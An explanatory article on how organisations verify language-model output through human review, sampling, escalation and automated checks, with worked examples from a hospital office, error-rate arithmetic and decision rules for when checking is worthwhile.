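# Human review and automated verification of language model output in professional work

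## What does it mean to verify a model's output before it is used?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. Hospitals, law firms, banks and software companies now use language models to draft letters, answer questions, write database queries and produce code, and some of the output is wrong. Verifying an output means confirming that it meets a given requirement before a person relies on it or another program acts on it. A person, a program, or both in turn can do this. Often neither does, and the output is used unverified.

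### Why fluent text can still be wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the request and the text so far, adds a likely one, and repeats. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts each next token well across a huge body of text. Nothing in that text marks which statements are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern. A model that has rarely or never encountered someone's birthday in training can still produce a date that looks right. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

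In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, at least 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Later stages of training remove many of these mistakes, but most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who try to maximize scores end up with models that guess. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong because it declined to answer the rest.

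Models have since become better at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, measures how often a model that fails to give the correct answer gives a wrong one instead of a partial answer or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and the next lowest is 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, at 68%. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary office work.

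A model's wording gives little help in telling good answers from bad. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got a statistical method, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all specific and wrong. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two kinds of text for 100 hospital stays. The model's narratives were of comparable quality and equally popular with readers, but they were more likely to contain errors, though mostly ones with little potential for harm. William Small, who led a study of such drafts at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that reading a draft can convince clinicians it is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, or to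 miss what it leaves out.

### Three tasks from one hospital office

Suppose a hospital office uses a model for three jobs.

A doctor asks a language model what the hospital's guideline recommends for a patient who takes a blood thinner and needs an operation. The model answers in a paragraph. The doctor could look the answer up in the guideline, but that would take the time that the model was supposed to save.

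A manager wants to know how many patients came back within thirty days of leaving the hospital last year. The model writes a database query, a short text specifying which records the hospital's database should find and count. Queries, filled forms and program code are structured outputs, meaning outputs in a formal notation with defined syntax. The database runs the query and returns a number, but it would also return a number for many incorrect queries.

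A discharge letter tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. Goldsmith, a researcher at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, writes that it should cover test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up, and that clinicians gather this information by hand from a record that is about 80% free text. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* links the letter's quality to medication safety, whether patients keep to their follow-up, and the risk of readmission within thirty days. If a model drafts the letter and a physician corrects the draft before it goes out, the physician is post-editing.

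### Who or what does the checking

In human review, a person examines an output and can correct or reject it before it takes effect. Aron Lindberg, a professor of information systems, points out in IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* that the common industry phrase "human in the loop" covers two different jobs. Some people work with the system throughout, choosing among the alternatives it generates. Others check the output at the end of a process designed to be as automated as possible, and their check can become a formality. Aalto University's teaching page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. For example, a consultant who signs a discharge letter takes responsibility for it, whether or not she has compared it with the patient's record.

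In automated verification, software tests an output against stated criteria and accepts or rejects it without human review. The software may be a checker, which applies fixed rules. Checkers include parsers, which test whether a text follows a formal grammar; test suites, which run a program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones; and proof checkers, which check a formal proof step by step. The software may also be a verifier model, which is a language model or other learned model that scores another model's output.

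Any check needs a specification, which states what a correct output must satisfy, and somebody has to write it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking research results that AI systems produce. No algorithm can determine whether the "natural numbers" in a claim include zero, or whether a printed decimal is exact or rounded, until the person responsible has chosen a reading. Under the proposed procedure, that person states the claims and the acceptance conditions before any tool runs. Published default rules settle any remaining readings, also in advance, so that the software cannot switch to whichever reading is easiest to confirm. Similarly, the manager in the readmission query must decide whether a planned return for a second operation counts as a readmission.

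### Five arrangements

An organisation must also choose how much of the output gets checked at all.

Verification can mean having a person review every output. *Physician reported safety outcomes* describes a pilot at one academic hospital unit from August to October 2025, in which a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries each night and emailed them to physicians, who reviewed them and decided whether to use them. Such a review is only useful if people actually read the output. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had tried a system that helps researchers review scientific literature how much they trusted its summaries without additional human checking, and 22 of them answered 4 or 5 out of 5. That is a large share, about a third, though the ratings reflect attitudes after a short session, and nobody recorded which checks these people would really have skipped.

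Reviewing a sample takes less work than reviewing everything. A person who reads, say, one letter in twenty can estimate how often the system errs, but any errors in the unread letters remain. Reviewers can also sample within a single long document by checking a few randomly chosen claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyzes mathematically how much a clean result from such a check should raise trust in the whole document. The increase is smaller than one might hope. Suppose a letter contains 20 statements, 2 of them false, and a reader checks 5 at random. The chance of missing both false statements is (15 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 55%. If the reader initially thought the letter was equally likely to be sound or to contain two false statements, a clean check should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 64%.

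When people review only flagged cases, software sorts the outputs and passes the doubtful ones to a person, a step called escalation. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run model-based systems for real users. All the teams that used a model to judge outputs also used human reviewers. The judge model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest to guard against errors that the flagging misses.

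Some organisations rely only on automated checks, which is common where models write code. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) sorted fifty published recipes for letting a coding system work in repeated rounds without step-by-step instructions. Half rely mainly on deterministic checks, eleven on a model as judge, and one on a human checkpoint.

The remaining possibility is no check, where output goes straight into use. It is hard to establish how often this happens. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows for n8n, a tool that connects software services, and found a person between the model and an external action in only 2.78% of them. In 68.32%, the output reached the action directly or through further program logic, but this figure includes workflows both with and without automated checks. By contrast, 74% of respondents to a 2025 survey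 by Pan and colleagues reported human checking, 52% a model as judge and 42% fixed rules (respondents could name several). Only 31 people answered that question, and their answers cover checking during development as well as in daily operation. The 2.78% figure counts only workflows with a human step built in before the action, and a workflow file does not show whether somebody reads the result later. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither gives a good estimate for offices in general.

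### What a check can establish

"It passed the check" can mean several things, and trouble starts when a reader takes one of them for another.

An output is well formed if it obeys the rules of its format. A parser can check the readmission query almost instantly, and a simple program can confirm that a discharge letter has a section on medication. Many automated checks test for little more than this. In the n8n workflows, the checks that ran after the model mainly tested for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous outputs.

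An output agrees with a given source if what it states matches a named document or record. For example, an answer about a guideline passes if the guideline recommends what the model wrote. To make this comparison easier, NYU Langone now links every fact in a generated summary back to its source, Becker's Hospital Review reports. These links help reviewers check the facts in a draft but don't help them notice a missing allergy, because a fact the model left out has no link.

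An output is right for the purpose if it does the job it is needed for. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a verifier model that may accept an answer about a financial report even though it uses the wrong reporting year. The figure may be copied correctly from the report and still answer a different question. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, found that 6.8% of the model's summaries scored low on completeness because they omitted information, not because they fabricated it. Every sentence in such a summary can match the patient's record while the summary leaves out something the family doctor needs to know. The guideline answer has a similar problem if the model used last year's edition.

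A program can test whether an output is fit for its purpose only to the extent that someone has written that purpose down, which is often not done in office work. Pan and colleagues think this is why the teams they studied rely on people, since customer support, personnel work and compliance require expertise that syntax checks do not capture.

### Counting the errors that get through

The same four measures apply whether a person or a program does the checking. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check detects. A false rejection is a correct output that the check rejects. The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and the released-output error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

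Suppose the model drafts 1,000 discharge letters and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong letters and none of the correct ones. This removes 30 wrong letters and leaves 20 among the 970 that are released. The residual error rate is 20 in 1,000 drafted letters, or 2%, and the released-output error rate is 20 in 970 released letters, or 2.06%. The table shows variations on this example.

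| What happens to the 1,000 letters | Released | Wrong among them | Residual error rate | Released-output error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Reviewer catches 60% and withdraws them | 970 | 20 | 2% | 2.06% |
| Reviewer catches 60% and corrects them | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| Reviewer catches and withdraws 60%, and also holds back 10% of the correct letters | 875 | 20 | 2% | 2.29% |

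The two error rates are nearly equal here because almost all answers are released, but they differ more when a system releases few. Cho and Sun write b for the share of all tasks on which the system releases a wrong answer and r for the share on which it releases any answer, so the error rate among released answers is b/r. In their test on financial questions, the system eventually released answers to about 24% of tasks and sent the rest to experts. Around 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, which is roughly 0.3% of all tasks. Both figures are correct, but a client who receives a released answer should care about the 1.2%.

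*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before the check, β the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and α the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (one minus the catch rate). The share of correct outputs among those accepted is then

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.95, β = 1 and α = 0.4, the share of accepted letters that are correct is 0.979, or 950 out of 970. The check multiplies the odds that a letter is correct by β/α, here 2.5, which raises them from 19 to 1 to 47.5 to 1. A check that accepts wrong letters at the same rate as correct ones leaves the odds unchanged, however long it takes.

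By the same formula, if a better model gets only 10 letters in 1,000 wrong and the same reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, 4 wrong letters remain among 994. But the reviewer may catch a smaller share, because a better model may make fewer obvious mistakes while still making those that are hard to see.

An office cannot calculate these rates from its own log, which records only what the reviewer accepted and rejected. To measure the released-output error rate, someone has to recheck letters that passed. Cho and Sun do this before deployment by having experts judge answers from trial tasks that the verifier model has already accepted. Measuring the catch rate takes more work because someone must also establish whether the letters the reviewer rejected were actually wrong.

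## When is it reasonable to use an output without checking it?

In May 2025 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, described two situations in which a model that makes mistakes is still useful at work. In one, checking the output takes less time than doing the work. For example, someone who needs a product that meets a list of specifications can check one product against the list much faster than they can search the market. In the other, errors don't matter, as when a writer asks a model for ideas or criticism of a draft. Narayanan also advised people to choose specific uses in advance, with known benefits and risks, because people who turn to a model whenever they feel like it are unlikely to think through what could go wrong.

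It is reasonable to skip checking an output only when an error would be harmless. A quick check is a reason to use the model and then check the output. Much office work fits neither case, because the output is probably right, but an error would do some damage and a check would take some time.

### A rule with two limits

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derived a rule for readers of research papers, such as journal referees, who have more papers than time and must choose whether to ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. The same rule works for a model's output. Let ρ be the probability that the output is correct (in Kuhle's version, the author's reputation), V the value of using a correct output, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of a check.

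Ignoring the output is worth 0. Trusting it gains V if it is right, which has probability ρ, and loses D if it is wrong, so trusting is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D on average. Checking loses c every time, but the output is then used only if it is right, so checking is worth ρV − c on average. Checking is therefore better than ignoring the output when ρ is above c/V, and better than trusting it when ρ is below 1 − c/D.

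Suppose a correct output is worth 100, a wrong one does damage of 1,000 and a check costs 20, all in the same currency. The office should then check outputs whose probability of being right is between 20/100 = 0.20 and 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98. It should ignore outputs below that range and use those above it without checking. The table gives the average value of each choice, including a check that catches only half the errors.

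| Probability that the output is correct | Ignore | Check that catches every error | Check that catches half the errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −10 | −460 | −890 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 30 | −220 | −450 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 70 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 77 | 62 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 79 | 74 | 89 |

The upper limit depends only on the damage from an error and the cost of checking. It does not depend on V, the value of a correct output, because people get to use the correct outputs whether or not they check. An office's need for an answer is therefore not a reason to skip the check.

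As the cost of a check rises, the two limits move towards each other and meet at c = VD/(V + D), about 91 in this example. Above that cost, checking is never worthwhile, and the office should use an output unchecked if it is at least D/(V + D), or 91%, likely to be right, and otherwise ignore it. The same is true when an error does less harm than a check costs. For example, if a bad suggestion in a brainstorming session wastes 10 worth of somebody's time, a check that costs 20 isn't worthwhile at any ρ. This is Narayanan's case of errors that don't matter.

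Other fields reached similar rules long before language models. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two limits for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower limit, treat without further testing if it is above the upper limit, and order the test only if it is between them. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) explains a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers in 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. With the numbers above, that share is 20/1,000, or 2%, which is equivalent to the upper limit of 0.98 on the probability that an output is correct.

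### When the alternative is doing the work by hand

A hospital office that rejects a letter drafted by a language model still has to write one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this extra work in its model of a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and use the result unchecked, or give it to the system and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task.

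Suppose for simplicity that work done by hand is always right and that a check finds every error. Let h be the time the work takes by hand, c the time a check takes, and ρ the probability that the output is right. Checking the output, and doing the work by hand when the output is wrong, takes c + (1 − ρ)h on average. This is less than h only if c is less than ρh, so it isn't quite enough for checking to be faster than doing the work. If a manager needs 60 minutes to write a database query and 20 minutes to check one, checking the model's queries saves time over writing them by hand only if the model gets more than a third of them right.

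If checking a model's output takes as long as doing the work, using the model and checking its output saves no time. This can happen with a legal argument, when the only way to check it is to read the cases and reconstruct it. The office then benefits from the model only if it finds a faster way to check the output or trusts it without checking.

The cost of a check also depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, and more papers compete for it as the cost of writing falls. Each check then displaces a more valuable one, so c rises and the range of papers worth checking narrows from both sides. If writing costs nothing, readers check almost nothing and rely on the author's reputation. The range widens again only if the attention a check takes falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*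 (2026) makes a related argument about the whole economy, that the cost of automating work keeps falling while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. A hospital that triples its output of draft letters with the same physicians should therefore expect less checking per letter, even if nobody decides to check less.

### When the check misses errors

In a footnote, Kuhle considers a check that detects an error only with probability η, which is its catch rate. The share 1 − η of the errors still does its damage, so a checked output is worth

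ρV − (1 − ρ)(1 − η)D − c.

A check that catches a fraction η of errors saves (1 − ρ)ηD compared with trusting the output, so it is worthwhile only while ρ is below 1 − c/(ηD). If η is 0.5, that upper limit falls from 0.98 to 0.96. At ρ = 0.97, using a perfect check yields 97 − 20 = 77, while trusting the output yields 97 − 30 = 67. Using a check that catches half the errors yields only 97 − 15 − 20 = 62, so the office would do better without it.

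The lower limit moves much further, from 0.20 to 520/600, or about 0.87. At ρ = 0.80, for example, a perfect check makes the output worth using, but a check that misses half the errors lets through so much damage that the office should discard the output or do the work by hand. With a poor check, the office should therefore use some outputs unchecked and stop using others. Below a catch rate of about 22%, the check is not worth 20 for any ρ.

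This matters because reviewers do miss errors, and an office that assumes a perfect reviewer will overestimate what the review is worth.

False rejections also lower the value of checking, though Kuhle's formula leaves them out. Suppose a reviewer catches every wrong output but also discards 10% of the correct ones. At ρ = 0.97, checking is then worth 0.9 × 97 − 20 = 67.3, compared with 67 for trusting the output, so nearly all of its advantage is gone.

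An office can often choose among several checks. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a rule for this, which they tested almost entirely on simulated data. If we ignore new errors that arise after the check, a more expensive check is worthwhile when its extra cost is no more than the extra damage it prevents, which is D times the probability of an error times the gain in catch rate. Suppose a quick look costs 5 and catches 60% of the errors. At ρ = 0.97 it is worth 97 − 12 − 5 = 80, compared with 77 for the perfect check, which costs 15 more but prevents only 12 more in damage. If D were 2,000, the perfect check would be worth more, at 77 compared with 68.

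Anand and Singh also model a low-effort check that relies on the same tool as the work, and so catches a smaller share of errors when the tool is faulty. For example, a program that compares a discharge letter with an outdated medication list will miss errors that come from the list if the model used the same list to write the letter.

### Errors that show, and damage that nobody can undo

D is an average over all the errors a model makes on a task, and it depends on what happens after release. Some errors become obvious in use. A misspelt table name in a query produces an error message, so the manager asks for a new query. But a query that counts planned returns as readmissions produces a believable number, which may end up in the annual report. Noticing an error helps only while somebody can still reverse its effects, which is possible for a figure in an internal table but not for a dose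 a patient has swallowed.

Suppose 80% of errors are noticed immediately and cost 50 each to fix, while the other 20% stay hidden and cost 1,000 each. The average cost of an error is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 240, and the upper limit falls from 0.98 to about 0.92. The office can therefore use more outputs without checking them than if every error cost 1,000.

The same arithmetic explains why a better model may need nearly as much checking as the one it replaces. If a model is wrong 10% of the time with this mix of errors, 8% of its outputs are visibly wrong and 2% are wrong in a way nobody notices. The expected damage per output is 0.10 × 240 = 24. If the developers then remove all the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the expected damage only falls from 24 to 20.

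The damage an error does also depends on when someone finds it. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* describes how manufacturing defects do more damage the later they turn up. A faulty part that gets past the receiving dock disrupts assembly, one that gets past assembly may force workers to take the product apart, and one that reaches the market may harm a customer. An office can therefore reduce D without checking anything more, for instance by holding letters overnight before sending them, or by running record-changing queries on a copy of the database first.

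Error counts alone give little idea of D. *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability* tested five models on 20 common questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy. The raters found factual inaccuracies in 19 of the 100 answers, 18 of them from one model, but rated none of the answers as potentially harmful to patients. In other cases, a few severe errors can account for most of the average. If one error in a hundred does damage of 100,000, that error alone adds 1,000 to D. A test that finds 19 errors could easily miss such a case.

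### Who bears the damage

The rule gives the right answer only if the person applying it counts all the harm. Suppose a wrong letter does 100 units of harm to the clerk who sends it, in the form of an unpleasant conversation with the manager, and 900 to the patient. At ρ = 0.97, checking is worth 77. Trusting is worth 97 − 3 = 94 if the clerk counts only their own harm, but 97 − 30 = 67 if they include the patient's, so the clerk should check.

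Huang and colleagues model this conflict between workers and the institutions that employ them. A worker in the model may skip checks that the institution would want, even if the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the system's accuracy. A small difference in how well two people can check may lead one to check the output and the other to delegate without looking. A more accurate AI system can make results worse, because people who check badly and used to do the work themselves now find it worthwhile to delegate it. The problem grows when workers overestimate the system's accuracy.

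Huang and colleagues show how an institution could fit the model to its own records, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI system for images. The clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the system alone did so in 36.8%. With the system's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The difference between 44.7% and 39.5% is only two X-rays, so the example is an illustration, not evidence that such systems make clinicians worse. It does show that an employer should look for both time saved by the worker and errors passed on to somebody else.

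One remedy in the model is for the institution to reward checking it can observe, which leads more workers to check. The institution then needs evidence that a reviewer checked, and a signature alone isn't enough.

### Not knowing how likely the output is to be right

In the running example, an office should check the output at ρ = 0.97 and trust it at ρ = 0.99, but few offices know their error rate that precisely. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, three reviewers rated 36 answers from each of four models on diet for patients with cirrhosis, a liver disease. All three gave full marks for following the guidelines to 36 of ChatGPT's answers, 35 of Claude's, 31 of DeepSeek's and 23 of Qwen's. The results differ enough that an office should not use one model's figure to estimate another's.

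Even 36 correct answers out of 36 are too few to justify trust here. A model with a true error rate of 8% would still get 36 answers in a row right about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence, reviewers would need about 149 consecutive correct answers. Laplace's rule of succession, which *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* applies to deliveries of car parts, is a less strict test. It assumes that all success rates are equally likely at the start and estimates the chance of another success after n successes and no failures as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 36 correct answers, the estimate is 37/38, or 97.4%, which is still below 98%.

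A model's average accuracy also doesn't show how reliability varies between outputs. A model may be right about common drugs nearly every time but unreliable about rare ones. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that give every output an automatic score, which takes few resources, and can then request a trustworthy check that takes many more, such as inspection by a person. They find that the score's calibration and sharpness both matter. A score is calibrated if, for example, outputs that score 0.9 are right 90% of the time. It is sharp if it is often close to 0 or 1. If 97% of outputs are right, a program that scores every output 0.97 is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

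In the running example, a sharp score cuts checking by 90% and increases the value the office gets from the model. With an average ρ of 0.97 and no way to tell outputs apart, the office does best by checking everything, which is worth 77 per output. Now suppose a score divides the outputs into 90% that are right with probability 0.995 and 10% that are right with probability 0.745, which gives the same average ρ. Trusting the larger group is worth 94.5 per output and checking the smaller one is worth 54.5, so the average across all outputs is 90.5.

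If the score is calibrated, the best policy in Kiyani and colleagues' analysis again has two limits. The system rejects outputs that score below the lower limit, accepts those above the upper limit, and runs a more resource-intensive check on the rest. The researchers tested a version that adjusts the limits as it goes. On small Sudoku puzzles, running the check at every step led to 44.2% of puzzles solved, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The selective policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and a system that relied on the score alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest set of mathematics problems, where the score was less decisive. There the policy reached 60% with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 for checking everything.

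The policy also checks a few high-scoring outputs at random, as the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do, because otherwise nobody would find out if the score became less reliable. But it controls error rates averaged over all outputs, so a hospital could meet its overall target while the letters from one ward were much worse than the rest.

People already make rough judgments of this kind. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of self-reported habits, 38% of participants said they always verify a model's answers and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant described checking more when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Impact corresponds to D, and whether an answer seems illogical offers a guess at ρ, though a poor one for errors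 that look sensible. Lack of knowledge makes a check more necessary but also harder, and the study found that people who did not verify mostly lacked the expertise to do it.

### Checking part of a long document

As the earlier letter with 20 statements showed, a clean check of a few random claims raises trust in a whole document only modestly. *More Claims, Less Evidence* calls the probability that a document is reliable, given that it has passed such a check, the predictive value of pass. Suppose a document contains n claims and an unreliable one has f false claims among them. The reviewer checks b claims at random. The probability q that an unreliable document passes is the number of ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b claims from all n. If p is the probability before the check that the document is reliable, the predictive value of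 pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If an unreliable document contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reader checks 5 at random, the probability q that the check finds no false claims is (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 0.763. A reader who thought the document had a 0.5 probability of being reliable should therefore raise it only to 0.567 after a clean check.

To test the formula, the researchers assembled documents from FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims labeled by whether evidence in texts and tables supports them. Half of the documents were unreliable, with 2 unsupported claims each, and each check covered 5 claims. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the formula, show how many claims a reviewer must check for a document that passes to have an 80% or 90% probability of being reliable.

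| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass | All documents that pass | Predictive value of pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.0% | 61.0% | 82.0% | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 88.0% | 94.0% | 53.2% | 40 | 53 |

As documents get longer, more of them pass, but a pass becomes weaker evidence that a document is correct. A manager who saw only the pass rate rise from 61% to 94% might conclude that quality had improved. When errors made up one claim in five at every length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 81.9% to 76.1%. Spot checks are therefore weakest for nearly perfect documents, which good models often produce.

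A starting probability of one half is pessimistic for an office whose model usually works. If 95% of the letters are reliable, a clean check of 5 claims in 40 raises the probability that a letter is reliable to 96.1%. The reader can be fairly confident, but was almost as confident before the check. The check has a catch rate of 1 − 0.763, or about 24%, so it prevents 0.05 × 0.237 × 1,000, or about 12, in expected damage per letter. It is worth doing only if reading the five claims costs less than that.

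Using a document that has passed review is better than ignoring it when the probability that it is sound is at least D/(V + D), where V is the value of using a sound document and D is the damage from using a faulty one. Here that threshold is 91%. If a 40-claim document has a 50% chance of being sound before review, the reviewer would have to check 27 claims for a pass to raise that chance to 91%.

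These results come from artificial documents, and the experiment judged every sampled claim by its correct label. A real reviewer will misjudge some claims, so unreliable documents will pass more often. Reviewers can also choose which claims to check instead of sampling at random. A physician reviewing a discharge letter can check the medication list first, where an error would do the most harm, and may catch more of the dangerous errors than the formula predicts. The study did not test such targeted checks.

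### The guideline question

Suppose that, for the doctor's question about the patient who uses a blood thinner and needs an operation, a correct answer is worth 100, a wrong one does damage of 1,000, and the effort of looking it up in the guideline counts as a loss of 20. Checking the model's answer against the guideline takes as much effort as doing without the model, so the choice is between trusting the answer and opening the guideline. Trusting is better only if the error rate is below 20/1,100, or about 1.8%.

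The best figure for comparison comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which tested a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines. An expert who did not know the system's verdicts reviewed 100 claims that its verifier model had accepted and found 5 of them wrong. After correcting for extra claims in the sample that a second judge model had disputed, the study estimated an error rate of 3.2% (range 0.7% to 6.7%). The break-even rate of 1.8% lies inside that range, so the review does not show whether the doctor should trust such a system. A model without a verifier would probably have a higher error rate.

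None of the five errors would have been obvious to a reader. Two answers gave the threshold for rapid heart rhythms as 175 beats per minute, but the guideline's threshold is 170. Another claim presented a class IIa recommendation, which means doctors should consider a treatment, as class I, which means the guideline recommends it. Even a doctor who knows the field could miss either kind of error.

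A cheaper check would change the calculation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines models that attach a verbatim quotation from a clinical guideline to each claim, so that a reader can compare one sentence with one passage. Suppose this comparison costs 3 and the doctor looks up the guideline only if the comparison fails. With an error rate of 3.2%, the choices are worth:

- 64.8 for trusting the answer,
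- 80 for looking it up,
- 96.4 for comparing it with the quotation, if the comparison catches every error,
- 79.1 for the same comparison, if it catches half the errors.

So the quotation is more useful to the doctor than looking the answer up only if comparing the answer with the quotation catches at least slightly more than half the errors. It may not catch that many, because a genuine quotation can leave out an exception that appears two pages later and applies to this patient. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' belief that the citations supported an answer was associated with correcting their own mistakes, but also with abandoning correct answers when the system was wrong.

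Disagreement between two judge models may be a better guide to which claims the doctor should check. In the cardiology test, 27.3% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims drawn at random. At a 2.2% error rate, the expected loss from trusting an answer unchecked is about 24, close to the effort of looking it up, while at 27.3% the expected loss is about 300. A hospital could also have one expert check the answers to common questions for all its doctors, so that each check serves many uses.

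For this patient, a damage estimate of 1,000 is probably far too low. Stopping a blood thinner too early can lead to a stroke, stopping it too late can lead to a severe bleed, and neither is reversible. If D is 10,000, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.2%, far below what a review of 100 claims could establish, so the doctor should open the guideline. She can still use the model's answer unchecked to find the right chapter, because she will notice immediately if it is the wrong one.

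## Is a model's answer like advice from a fallible colleague?

The doctor with the question about the blood thinner could also ask a colleague who specialises in blood disorders. She would probably act on the answer without checking it, even though specialists are sometimes wrong. Professionals routinely rely on each other this way. A partner in a law firm takes an associate's word on a filing deadline, and an accountant copies a figure from a colleague's spreadsheet. If a model is wrong no more often than the colleague, its answers seem to deserve the same treatment.

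The argument is hard to dismiss because the rule for skipping a check uses only the probability that the answer is right, the damage a wrong one would do and the effort of checking. It makes no difference whether a person or a program gave the answer. Distrusting the model can also do harm. The haematologist may be on leave, and if she is wrong more often than the model, a hospital that skips checks only on people's answers will harm more patients. Anyone who wants to treat the model and the colleague differently has to show that one of the three quantities differs even when their average error rates are equal.

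### How often professionals are wrong

In *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice*, Avery and colleagues (2013) reviewed 6,048 prescription items and found errors in 296 of them (4.9%). Eleven of the errors were severe, or about 1 for every 550 items reviewed.

Office work is no less prone to error. Raymond Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998) collected experiments and audits in which people typically got a few percent of cells wrong. If 2% of formulas are wrong, independently of each other, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

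Lawyers can miss most of the relevant documents in a search without knowing it. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

These studies count different things, so none gives an error rate for the haematologist, but they make the argument's main premise plausible. The 3.2% error rate that researchers estimated for the system answering questions from heart guidelines would not be unusual among their results.

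### Emergency summaries by physicians and by a model

Emergency physicians usually open their notes with a "one-liner", a single sentence on who the patient is, what matters in their history and why they have come. Colleagues read and act on it, generally without checking it against the record. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compares one-liners written by physicians with those written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

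The researchers gave the model up to seven notes from the patient's previous hospital stay. The model picked the notes relevant to the patient's complaint, then wrote the sentence using three physicians' one-liners from similar cases as examples. Twenty-one emergency physicians read the same notes and rated both sentences for each of 99 visits from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| | Model | Physician |
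|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Visits in which the reviewer preferred this summary (11 ties) | 50 | 38 |

The preferences alone could be due to chance. Excluding ties, the model won 56.8% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%). The difference in accuracy ratings is too large to be due to chance, but the design favored the model. The physicians who wrote the original sentences had talked to the patient, while the reviewers had only the notes the model used, so a true detail missing from the notes could look made up. Golchini and colleagues dropped 12 evaluations in which the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one the model received, and they call the remaining differences likely upper bounds. Each case also had only one reviewer.

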